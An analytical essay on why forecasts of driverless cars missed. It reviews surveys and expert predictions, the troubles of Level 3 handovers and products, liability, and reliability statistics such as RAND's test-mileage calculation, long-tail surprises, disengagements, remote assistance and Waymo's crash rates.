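The World Economic Forum worked with BCG on a report about driverless cars in 2015 and published a more cautious forecast ten years later. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Connected Automated Driving's summary of the Forum's white paper, contrasts the new forecast with earlier ones, and some current ones, of wide adoption during the 2020s. The Forum now expects technical, regulatory and economic difficulties to delay large-scale use.

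### Surveys of the public and professionals

Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked people online when most cars in their country would be able to drive fully automatically. They ran 15 surveys between June 2014 and January 2019 and got usable answers from 18,970 people in 128 countries. The median answer was 2030, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2025 to 2050.

In the surveys of 2014 to 2016, 15–22% of people answered 2020, but by 2018 only 3–5% did. Some of this change was inevitable, because by late 2018 it was clear that most cars would not be driving themselves in just over a year. The share answering exactly 2030 rose from 16–20% to 22–26%, so some people may have swapped one round number for the next. The median stayed between 2030 and 2035 throughout.

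More than 5,000 people gave a year in two or more surveys. Between their first and last answers, 39% moved to a later year and 35% to an earlier one, so individual opinions shifted less clearly than the fall in the share answering 2020 suggests. The mix of countries also changed, with Venezuelans rising from 2% of respondents in the first survey to 41% in the last, but Bazilinskyy and colleagues found that the share answering 2020 fell within individual countries too.

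The median forecast will almost certainly fail, because it concerns most cars on the road rather than the first one on sale. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, went on sale in 1995 and took 20 years to reach most registered American cars. If a carmaker sold the first fully automatic car in 2027 and the technology spread equally fast, most American cars would not have it until 2047. Some respondents may have had a less demanding technology in mind, because most of the surveys did not define "fully automatically".

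People who had heard of Google's driverless car or Tesla's Autopilot gave earlier dates than people who hadn't. Technical training may have had the opposite effect. When Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked the same question of 38 students and staff in an engineering faculty at Delft University of Technology, the median answer was 2040, compared with 2028 among 113 online respondents from the Netherlands. The Delft group was too small to show much about engineers in general, and even its median of 2040 now looks early.

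Professionals were more cautious than the public, although the questions differed. In 2014 Underwood surveyed 217 people at a conference on automated vehicles, about a third of them academics and a quarter from the car industry. Their median forecast for the first sale of fully automated cars in the United States was 2030, the year when the public expected most cars to be automatic. Underwood defined fully automated cars as ones that drive whole trips without human intervention on all kinds of road, in towns and the countryside.

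Begg's 2014 survey of London transport professionals asked when Level 4 vehicles would be commonplace on British roads. Ten per cent answered 2030, 20% 2040, 19% 2050 and 30% never. At most one in ten therefore shared the public's median expectation for 2030. It is too early to score the later dates, but "never" is a strong claim about a technology that now carries paying passengers in several countries.

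### Shladover, Litman and Urmson

Steven Shladover gave one of the most distant dates. In 2016, he wrote in Scientific American that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075, or at least not much before. He used to say that Level 5 would not be feasible until after 2040, but people began quoting that earliest possible date as his prediction.

It is too early to judge Shladover's 2075 forecast, but he also expected Level 4 within a decade, and he was right. He was less accurate about where it would appear. He listed parking garages, low-speed shuttles, separate lanes for buses and trucks, and private cars on freeways, but not city taxis, which are now the largest use of Level 4 on public roads. He also doubted that machine learning was an obvious solution, because two identical cars might behave differently after a year of learning from different traffic. Companies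 now rely heavily on machine learning, but they can avoid this problem by training and testing a system centrally and then installing the same version in every car.

Todd Litman, who runs the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, has been updating his forecast for more than a decade. *Ready or waiting?* (Litman, January 2014) assumed "for argument's sake" that fully autonomous cars would go on sale around 2020, but warned that they might not be available until the 2030s or 2040s. It called them "level four", then the top level on the American government scale it used. The table compares that article with two later editions of his report.

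| Edition | First cars on sale | Half of new cars | Half of all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | About 2020, possibly the 2030s or 2040s | 2040s | 2050s |
| June 2020 | Late 2020s | 2045 | 2060 |
| April 2026 | Late 2020s | 2045 | 2060 |

Litman took his adoption speeds from earlier car technologies. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years to saturate the American market, and airbags took 25. Cars also last a long time, so most cars on the road are still old ones when a new technology becomes standard. This made him much more cautious than Arbib and Seba, and so far his forecasts have been much more accurate.

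Litman's updates are less consistent than they look. Between 2014 and 2020 he moved his predicted launch date back by about eight years but still expected the cars to reach half of new sales in the 2040s. This shortened the time between the two, even though nothing he had seen suggested that people would adopt the cars faster. In April 2026 he still wrote that, optimistically, the cars would be safe and reliable "by 2025". His text puts half of new sales in 2045, but his table gives only 20–40% for the 2040s. He did warn that Level 5 might be infeasible for decades.

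Litman also expected the autonomous cars of the 2020s to be expensive novelties with a licensed driver at the wheel. That describes private cars fairly well, but driverless taxis have been open to the public since 2020.

Chris Urmson was an insider who led Google's self-driving project until 2016. Litman recalls that in 2015 Urmson predicted that his son, who would reach driving age in 2019, would never need a licence, which proved wrong. At a conference in Texas in March 2016, Urmson gave a much wider range. He said the technology might take three to 30 years and would come first to places with good weather and easy roads. Waymo opened to the public in suburban Phoenix four and a half years later, which fits both his range and his prediction about location.

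In 2019 Urmson expected "hundreds or maybe thousands" of self-driving vehicles on the road within five years. He was right, since Waymo was giving 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, which would take about 800 cars at its current rate of 18 rides per car per day. But as head of Aurora, he gave investors a single date for driverless trucks and missed it by at least 16 months.

### Rodney Brooks's table

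On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. Most give a year before which he thought an event would not happen. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before that year, so very late dates would have been safe. Brooks mostly avoided them, and several of his dates were early enough that they can already be tested.

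| Event | Brooks's earliest date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted driverless taxi service in a major US city | 2021 or 2022 | Cruise in San Francisco, June 2022 | Right, unless suburban Phoenix counts |
| Such services in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo, February 2026 | Right |
| Taxi in a major city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, by the end of 2024 | About eight years too late |
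| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities, October 2026 | Could still fail |
| Driverless taxis on all streets in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet | Could still fail |
| Major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027, and no later than 2031 | Not yet | Could still fail |

Brooks correctly predicted that the popular dates of 2020 to 2022 would be missed. Uber's internal baseline was 13 cities by 2022, while Brooks thought ten would take until at least 2025. In January 2020, Brooks (2020) described a public exchange in which he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of that year, and Tesla had none on the road by then.

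His first prediction in the table is harder to score. The 2020 scorecard gives its date as 2022 and the 2026 scorecard gives 2021, though Brooks writes that he has not changed the original text. Both dates fit Cruise's service in San Francisco. Waymo's public service in the Phoenix suburbs came earlier, but Brooks had already argued that Chandler, where Waymo started, was not a major city and that remote staff were supervising the cars.

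Brooks was clearly wrong about when driverless taxis would let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before his date of 2032. He objected that humans still helped the cars and that Waymo rarely dropped him right at his house. These are real limits, but his prediction described a service that could do what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis do, and Waymo now competes with them for the same trips.

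Brooks's recent predictions about Tesla have done worse. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". He thought a Tesla taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment, and said he would not be surprised if it never happened. Tesla began charging for rides in such a car, the Cybercab, that September, though the service is still small.

He also expected Waymo to go from five American cities to ten during 2026, and it had reached 15 by the end of October. His 50-city prediction would fail only if robotaxi companies reached 35 more in the next 14 months, or two and a half a month, and Waymo has been adding about one a month. The count could be closer to 50 than that pace suggests, because Brooks refers to the 100 biggest cities, not metropolitan areas. He notes that Chandler ranked 84th, so one service around Phoenix can cover several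 cities on the list. Even so, 50 by the end of 2027 looks unlikely.

### What the better forecasts had in common

Forecasts could also be too pessimistic. In the same 2014 feature as Litman's article, the transport consultant Jack Opiola wrote that "in our lifetimes" no car would drive itself through a busy city while the person inside read a newspaper. Passengers in San Francisco were taking such rides within about eight years. Like many of the optimists, Opiola made a single prediction for the whole technology and didn't consider that a company could start in the parts of a city its cars could handle.

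The better forecasters gave separate dates for the first service and for wide use. Keeney's launch date was useful even though her adoption forecast failed, because readers could use one without relying on the other. Brooks also gave different years for one city, 10 cities and 50 cities.

They also said where the cars would work. Litman quotes Raquel Urtasun, who was running a self-driving laboratory for Uber in 2017. She thought the industry was "fairly close" to self-driving on a small set of roads, but that nobody had a system reliable and safe enough to work everywhere. Both statements have held up for nine years. In 2016, Huei Peng, who directed a research centre at the University of Michigan, said it might be decades before a car could drive safely at any speed, on any road and in any weather.

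Wide ranges also made forecasts more likely to be right, but less useful for some decisions. Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe a group of 20 Dutch experts who estimated that between 7% and 61% of cars would be fully automated by 2050, depending on government policy. That range is likely to contain the answer, but an investor could not use it to choose between two companies. It is more useful to a city deciding whether to build a car park. In 2014, Paul Sorensen of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, advised transport planners to choose plans that would work at least reasonably well however driverless cars turned out, and that they could change as they learned more.

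## Why was Level 3 so troublesome?

In the 2016 Scientific American article where he put Level 5 in 2075, Steven Shladover wrote that Level 3 might be just as far off. People from some carmakers, he reported, had said they would not even attempt it. A Level 3 car lets the driver look away, and the hard part is getting someone who has stopped paying attention to take over while the car is moving.

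### The handover

A handover begins when the car reaches a limit of its operating domain or detects one ahead, such as roadworks or the end of a traffic jam. The car alerts the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration and keeps driving, perhaps more slowly. A driver who was reading puts down the book, looks up, works out what the surrounding traffic is doing and starts to steer or brake.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 papers on this sequence. They measure the *takeover time* from the alert to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10%. The *time budget* is how long the car has before it reaches its limit:

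*Time budget = takeover time + buffer*

The buffer gives the driver time to finish whatever the situation requires, such as a lane change. In the experiments for which Liang and colleagues could calculate both, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer in the recommended budgets was 6 seconds. So when the driver first turns the wheel, less than a third of the recommended time has passed. But drivers may take very early warnings for false alarms and ignore them.

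### How long people take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator with no emergency to respond to. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives the details. The car drove itself at 70 mph along a three-lane motorway, and at intervals a voice message and a dashboard symbol prompted the driver to take over. On one drive the participants had nothing else to do, and on another they read *National Geographic*. The median takeover time was 4.57 seconds when they weren't reading and 6.06 seconds when they were. The longest takeover time, 25.75 seconds, came from a driver who wasn't reading.

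The table converts these and other times into the distance a car covers at a steady speed.

| Time | What it represents | At 60 km/h (37 mph) | At 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | Average across earlier studies, many of them of emergencies | 45 m | 85 m |
| 4.57 s | Median, not reading | 76 m | 143 m |
| 6.06 s | Median, reading | 101 m | 190 m |
| 25.75 s | Slowest driver | 429 m | 806 m |
| 35–40 s | Time until steering was steady again | 580–670 m | 1,100–1,250 m |

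The last row comes from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), which studied 37 drivers in another simulator. After the automation switched off, the drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to hold the car steadily in its lane. They did better when the car handed over control at regular intervals than when it did so because they had looked away for too long, but on real roads, handovers prompted by roadworks wouldn't come at regular intervals.

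*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 analysis of 129 studies, found that people took longer to take back control when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on that analysis, pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that it used each study's average, so some individuals could have been much slower, and that collisions come from those outliers. To take invented numbers, if 100,000 cars each handed over control twice a day and one handover in a hundred took too long, there would be 2,000 late handovers a day.

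The experiments probably make handovers look easier than they would be in daily use. Eriksson's participants got a request every 30 to 45 seconds, while someone in a real Level 3 car might read undisturbed for an hour. Visual Expert cites a 2021 critique by de Winter, Stanton and Eisma, who argued that such tests are too short for drivers to become bored or to trust the system too much. On the other hand, Eriksson told his participants to take over only when they felt safe, so the slowest might have been quicker with a lorry stopped ahead. But he also warned in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that drivers given only about seven seconds' notice might swerve or brake harshly.

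### Google's test on its employees

Google had tried a simpler version of this on real roads. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), in autumn 2012 Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers signed forms promising to watch the road at all times and knew a camera was filming them.

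The Google employees who tested the cars liked them, and one said she now had the energy to exercise and cook after work. But they soon stopped paying attention. One turned round at 65 mph to look on the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) reports that Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, later showed reporters videos, filmed in 2013, of employees putting on make-up and napping at up to 56 mph. Krafcik said the company gave up on having the car hand control back to a human a couple of days after the nap, and decided to develop only cars that needed no driver. It also wanted to carry people who couldn't drive.

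This was strictly a test of Level 2, because the employees were supposed to be watching. It is stronger evidence against relying on people to supervise the car than against Level 3, which lets them look away and warns them when they have to take over. But it showed how quickly people stop paying attention to traffic, and a Level 3 driver has to regain that attention within seconds.

Ford and Volvo also planned to skip Level 3, but of the three companies only Waymo has delivered a driverless service.

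### Audi's missing switch

On 11 July 2017, Audi presented its A8 saloon as the first production car developed for Level 3 driving (Audi, 2017). Its "traffic jam pilot" would drive at up to 60 km/h on motorways with a physical barrier between the two directions, and the driver could watch the on-board television where the law allowed. Audi planned to introduce it and other automated features gradually from 2018.

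Audi sold the A8 with its Level 3 system switched off, and in spring 2020 the company announced that it would not activate the system in that generation of the car. Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020) quotes Audi's explanation that no country had a procedure for approving such a system in a mass-produced car. Germany had changed its traffic law in 2017 to let drivers hand over control, but Audi also needed technical approval for the equipment. According to J.D. Power's *Audi Traffic Jam Pilot Level 3 Driving Assistance Tech Delayed*, regulators in Geneva still hadn't agreed on an approval process three years after Audi announced the system.

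Regulation is a better explanation here than for most of the missed forecasts, and Audi had warned in 2017 that approvals would take time. But Audi also cited development costs, the few buyers it expected and the age of the model. Regulators adopted the missing rule within weeks, in June 2020, and Audi still left the system off.

### The UN rule and the cars that used it

UN Regulation No. 157 at first covered cars that kept to their lane at up to 60 km/h, on roads that had a central barrier and were closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The car has to check that the driver is in the seat, belted in and able to respond. If the driver ignores a takeover request for ten seconds, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

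Honda was the first to put a Level 3 car on the road. Japan approved its system in November 2020 for use in congested expressway traffic (Honda, 2020). Honda began leasing Legend saloons with the system on 5 March 2021 (Honda, 2021), and planned to build only 100. Level 4 was already available by then, because Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public five months before the leases began.

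Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and in late 2023 brought it to the United States, where it was the first system of its kind, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW followed in Germany in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3. BMW Group advertised in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) that the system also worked in the dark.

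| System | First available | Top speed | Other limits | Price | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi traffic jam pilot | Planned from 2018 | 60 km/h | Divided motorways | None set | Never activated |
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | March 2021, Japan | Congested traffic only | Expressways | Part of a leased car | Dropped |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | 2022, Germany; 2023, US | 95 km/h in Germany, 60 km/h in the US | Mapped motorways; in clear weather | About $2,500 a year in the US | Dropped from the S-Class |
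| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | March 2024, Germany | 60 km/h | No roadworks, rain or temperatures below 3°C | €5,110–6,000 | Dropped from the 7 Series |

Mercedes and BMW both withdrew Level 3 systems in 2026, for similar reasons. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in January and was expected to remove it from the updated EQS later in the year, EVMagz reported. BMW confirmed in March that the revised 7 Series would not have Level 3 either, according to BMWBlog. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) describes the technology as expensive and usable in few situations. CarExpert's *BMW axing eyes-off autonomous driving technology on flagship* reports that Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Fiat, has also stepped back from Level 3, and that Honda has dropped its system.

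China, by contrast, moved cautiously toward Level 3. In December 2025 its regulators approved two models, which may drive themselves at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing and up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

### Who is liable

The UN rule covers the equipment and leaves liability to national law. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that national law also decides where an approved car may use its system.

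In Germany the driver may look away while a Level 3 system is driving, but must take over promptly when asked or when the system obviously can no longer cope. The car's registered keeper, in practice the keeper's insurer, has to compensate a victim whether a human or the system was driving. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the system was defective. Audi's development chief, Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, went further, saying that the traffic jam pilot would move liability from the driver to the manufacturer, according to *Audi A8 won’t bring Traffic Jam Pilot this generation* (2020).

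Liability would be unclear if a car crashed eight seconds after alerting the driver to take over. The system would still be driving, but a court could find that the driver should have reacted sooner. The UN rule therefore requires the car to record when it issued the alert and when the driver took over. A manufacturer that accepts liability for the system takes on a cost it doesn't have at Level 2, where the driver is responsible throughout.

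### Nearly Level 4, for part of the benefit

The driver of a Level 3 car can help only with problems that the car notices early enough to hand over. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. It can give ten seconds' notice of a motorway exit or of roadworks on its map, but not of a tyre that falls off the lorry in front, which it has to deal with alone, as a Level 4 car would. It also needs backup brakes and steering, because a component may fail while the driver is reading. The main difference from a Level 4 motorway car is that a Level 3 car doesn't have to find a safe place to stop when it reaches its limits, but it does need equipment to monitor the driver.

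Level 3 offers the buyer much less than Level 4. Someone awake, sober and licensed must stay in the driver's seat, so people who can't drive still can't travel alone in the car, and a taxi company saves no wages.

Carmakers replied that Level 3 is workable in narrow conditions. BMW Group said that its system worked "very reliably even in the dark" and made driving safer and more comfortable. In a traffic jam, a driver who doesn't respond is more a nuisance than a danger, because a car doing 60 km/h can stop within about 35 metres with moderate braking and the traffic around it is slow too. Shladover had made the same exception in 2016, when he wrote that Level 3 might never happen outside stop-and-go traffic. The carmakers did turn the idea into approved products, which didn't happen with most of the forecasts in this field. But too few people bought the products to show whether they were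 safer than human drivers.

But those conditions also gave buyers few chances to use the system. A driver who spends five minutes of each working day in a suitable jam would use it for 73 hours over four years of 220 working days, so BMW's €5,110 option would cost about €70 an hour. At 20 minutes a day, it would cost about €17 an hour. BMW charges €1,450 for its newer Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road, according to BMWBlog. Particle News' *Mercedes-Benz pauses Level 3 Drive Pilot* reports that Mercedes is also promoting a cheaper Level 2 system, which works in cities and costs $3,950 for three years.

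TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that poor demand is only part of the explanation, because BMW's handover problem was "managed rather than solved". The two causes are hard to separate because carmakers kept the handover manageable by restricting the system to certain speeds, roads and weather, and these limits made the option poor value.

### The next set of dates

Carmakers are now promising Level 3 at full motorway speed. In October 2025 General Motors announced that it would sell "eyes-off" driving from 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. In January 2026 Ford also announced an eyes-off system for 2028. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi.

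Higher speeds would make Level 3 useful for whole motorway journeys, but they also weaken the carmakers' best safety argument. Moderate braking from 130 km/h takes about 163 metres, and the car may stop in a lane where others are still doing 130. To avoid that when a driver doesn't respond, the car would have to reach the hard shoulder by itself, and a car that can always do that hardly needs the driver as a backup.

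## Why did removing the driver take so long?

A driving system that makes one dangerous mistake every thousand miles can be a good Level 2 product. An American who drives a thousand miles a month would have to correct it about once a month, and the car would do nearly all the driving. Without a driver to correct it, the same system is unusable. Waymo's cars cover more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), so with one mistake every thousand miles they would make more than 4,000 dangerous mistakes a week. A company that wants to remove the driver may have to make its system a thousand times more reliable, although passengers would notice no difference on most trips.

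The driver also does jobs that have little to do with steering. Philip Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, lists several: coping with surprises, keeping the car out of conditions it wasn't designed for, and working out what a traffic rule requires in an odd situation. A carmaker can leave all of these to the driver of a Level 2 car.

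### Ten doublings

Suppose engineers double the average distance between dangerous mistakes every year. Going from a thousand miles to a million takes ten doublings, and so ten years, but the system can give a convincing demonstration at the start. If mistakes happen at random, the chance of a clean run is

*P = e^(−d ÷ m)*

where *d* is the length of the run and *m* is the average distance between mistakes. The table applies this to a 20-mile demonstration.

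| Average miles between dangerous mistakes | Chance of a clean demonstration | Mistakes a week in a fleet driving 4 million miles | Doublings needed to reach a million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 40,000 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 4,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 400 | 6.6 |
| 100,000 | 99.98% | 40 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.998% | 4 | 0 |

A journalist who took one ride in each car could not tell a car that fails once every thousand miles from one that fails once every million. Even a million miles between failures is not an especially high standard. Shladover calculated in Scientific American that Americans had one injury crash for every 64,000 hours of driving in 2011, and one fatal crash for every 3.3 million hours. At 30 mph, 64,000 hours is nearly two million miles.

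Engineers may not be able to keep doubling at a steady rate, because they find the common mistakes first. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, uses a formula from reliability engineering in which the failure rate falls as a power of the miles driven:

*failure rate = α × miles^(−β)*

Perrone, who runs a self-driving company, considers values between 0.3 and 0.5 for β, the exponent that relates reliability to miles driven. At 0.5, a hundred times more driving makes the system only ten times more reliable, so a thousandfold improvement takes a million times more driving. In one of his examples, the cars would need four trillion miles, more than all Americans drive in a year, to get down to one death per 100 million miles. He assumed his constants rather than measuring them, and Waymo's injury record after less than 300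 million driverless miles suggests that they are much too pessimistic. But diminishing returns of this kind would make early progress a poor guide to later progress.

### How many miles would prove it?

Even a company that had reached its target would struggle to prove it. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far test cars would have to drive to provide that proof.

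Call the chance of a failure in any one mile *F*. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − *F*)^*n*. To have confidence *C* that the true rate is below *F*, the cars must drive so far without failing that a system with rate *F* would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of doing the same:

*(1 − F)^n = 1 − C*

When *F* is tiny, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

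*n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ F*

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is lower (−ln(0.05) ÷ 1.09 per 100 million). At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

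The figure is a minimum because it assumes nobody dies during the test. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Testing the rates of less serious events takes much less driving. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so the formula gives 3.9 million miles, which the fleet could cover in about nine weeks.

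Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone. They did not show that the cars were unsafe, or that a company had to drive 275 million miles before removing the driver. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a company would have to put them all on the road before it knew how safe they were.

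Another participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Test miles add to what engineers already know from design reviews, simulations and track tests. Suppose, for illustration, that this earlier evidence leaves a 10% chance that a system kills someone every 20 million miles and a 90% chance that it kills someone every 200 million. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance that the system has the higher death rate falls to about 1%. If the engineers had started at 50%, it would still be almost 10%. Fewer test miles can therefore be enough, but only if a company has good evidence from other sources.

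Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Human drivers would injure about one person over that distance, so Google's record was almost no evidence of how often its cars would injure people, and no evidence of how often they would kill people. When Ford and BMW forecast self-driving cars for 2021, they were predicting when their cars would reach a standard of safety that nobody could yet measure. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, which is close to RAND's figure, but Waymo says this is still too few to compare rates of fatal crashes.

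### The long tail

The importance of the long tail of rare driving situations depends on how many kinds there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagined a system that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles and fix everything that goes wrong. The table gives his two cases and an intermediate one calculated the same way.

| Kinds of surprise | Average miles between surprises of any one kind | Share of kinds seen in a billion miles | Miles between surprises after the fixes |
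|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | Almost all | Very many |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | About 10% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 1% | 1.01 million |

All three systems look equally good before the test, and the developers meet about a thousand surprises with each. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, they see each kind about ten times and can fix all of them. If there are 100,000 kinds, nearly every surprise is new, and a thousand repairs make the car only 1% better.

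Koopman did not know which case was closest to real roads, and put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one of his slides. He argued that companies could not count on reaching the target by repeatedly driving, finding failures and fixing them. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he wrote that a car would also need to detect when it had met something new, so that it could stay safe without understanding what it saw.

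The table assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. If a system that learns from one badly parked lorry also copes better with thousands of other obstructions, it improves much faster than the table suggests. But the table also assumes that every repair works. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a Wired report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that systems which learn the whole driving task at once are easier to build but harder to correct.

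Ordinary things can also cause surprises. Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A training set can include plenty of people, poles and stop signs but not this combination.

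### Why takeover counts misled forecasters

California requires companies that test with a safety monitor to report *disengagements*, the occasions when the monitor takes over for safety or the system hands back control. These reports were among the few public sources of data on reliability, and Keeney based her launch date on them. She expected Google's cars to improve from about 5,000 miles between disengagements in 2016 to 50,000 by 2019.

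Waymo reported about 13,000 miles per disengagement in 2019, which is 1.4 doublings in three years. At that pace it would have reached a million miles in about 2033, but it opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Extrapolating from the later figures would therefore have been far too pessimistic, although the early figures had made optimists too hopeful.

Disengagement counts are a poor substitute for crash counts as a measure of safety. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers studied each disengagement afterwards to estimate what the car would have done by itself, and often concluded that it would have done nothing dangerous. A nervous monitor also takes over more often than a relaxed one, which makes a careful company look worse. The count leaves out mistakes that the monitor doesn't notice in time, as in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe.

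Companies also chose where to test, which makes their disengagement rates hard to compare. In California's reports for 2019, Baidu had a better rate than Waymo, with six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. With so few disengagements, the true average could have been anywhere from 8,000 to 49,000 miles. Yet Waymo opened a driverless service long before Baidu did.

### What made driverless service possible

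Waymo and its competitors improved their systems, but they also made the problem easier by geofencing their cars. A car confined to a limited area meets fewer unexpected situations. A taxi that stays in Phoenix, for example, will hardly ever meet ice. The company can also drive the same streets hundreds of times before removing the human monitor. Shladover wrote in 2016 that limiting where a system drives makes it much more feasible.

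Detailed maps record in advance where the lanes, kerbs, signals and permanent signs are. If the car detects a stop sign at a junction where its map has none, the mismatch suggests that a person may be holding it. Maps can be wrong, though, as Cruise's was when its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

Using several kinds of sensor helps because they fail in different conditions. Suppose cameras miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and so does lidar. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million times. If one camera miss in a hundred happens in conditions that also defeat lidar, such as thick fog, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million times. That is still a hundred times better than either sensor alone, which helps explain why most robotaxi developers have paid for lidar.

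Simulation lets developers test their software on events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. Waymo designed and ran this test itself. Koopman objects that simulation covers only what the engineers have thought of.

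Larger neural networks, trained on driving data from a whole fleet, have made the cars better at predicting what other road users will do. They are also the most promising way to handle combinations of circumstances that nobody has recorded. It is hard to tell how much they contributed, because Waymo added them while improving everything else.

### Remote assistance

Remote assistance did most to reduce dangerous failures, because a car that detects a problem, stops and asks for help has not failed dangerously. Waymo's cars in California stopped for help 161,824 times over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to regulator data reported by Hubbard, or about once every 200 miles and four times per 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter.

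Waymo's cars are far from finished if judged by how often they need advice, since a human driver who needed it every 200 miles would seem hopeless. But the stops take little labour. If each took two minutes of a person's time (an invented figure), the quarter's stops would occupy fewer than three people on average. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make money. These stops alone look affordable, though Waymo also needs people to advise moving cars and to handle breakdowns and sudden surges.

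Waymo says an independent audit found its remote-assistance programme in line with industry practice. Koopman considers the assistants essential to safety. If a car requests help with a traffic light and the assistant mistakes red for green, the car may run the light. He also points out that the car has to detect when it needs help, which is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant then needs enough time and information to understand the scene, which can take tens of seconds.

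Koopman thinks that robotaxis for general use are not viable without this help, and that catching enough rare cases to be safe is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. His long-tail argument has therefore held up as a forecast about cars that never need a human, but it was less useful for predicting when a taxi service could open.

### How the crash rates compare

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. According to Waymo, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. The company has since applied the same methods to its 271.3 million miles and found 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. Waymo had about three of these most serious crashes where human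 drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

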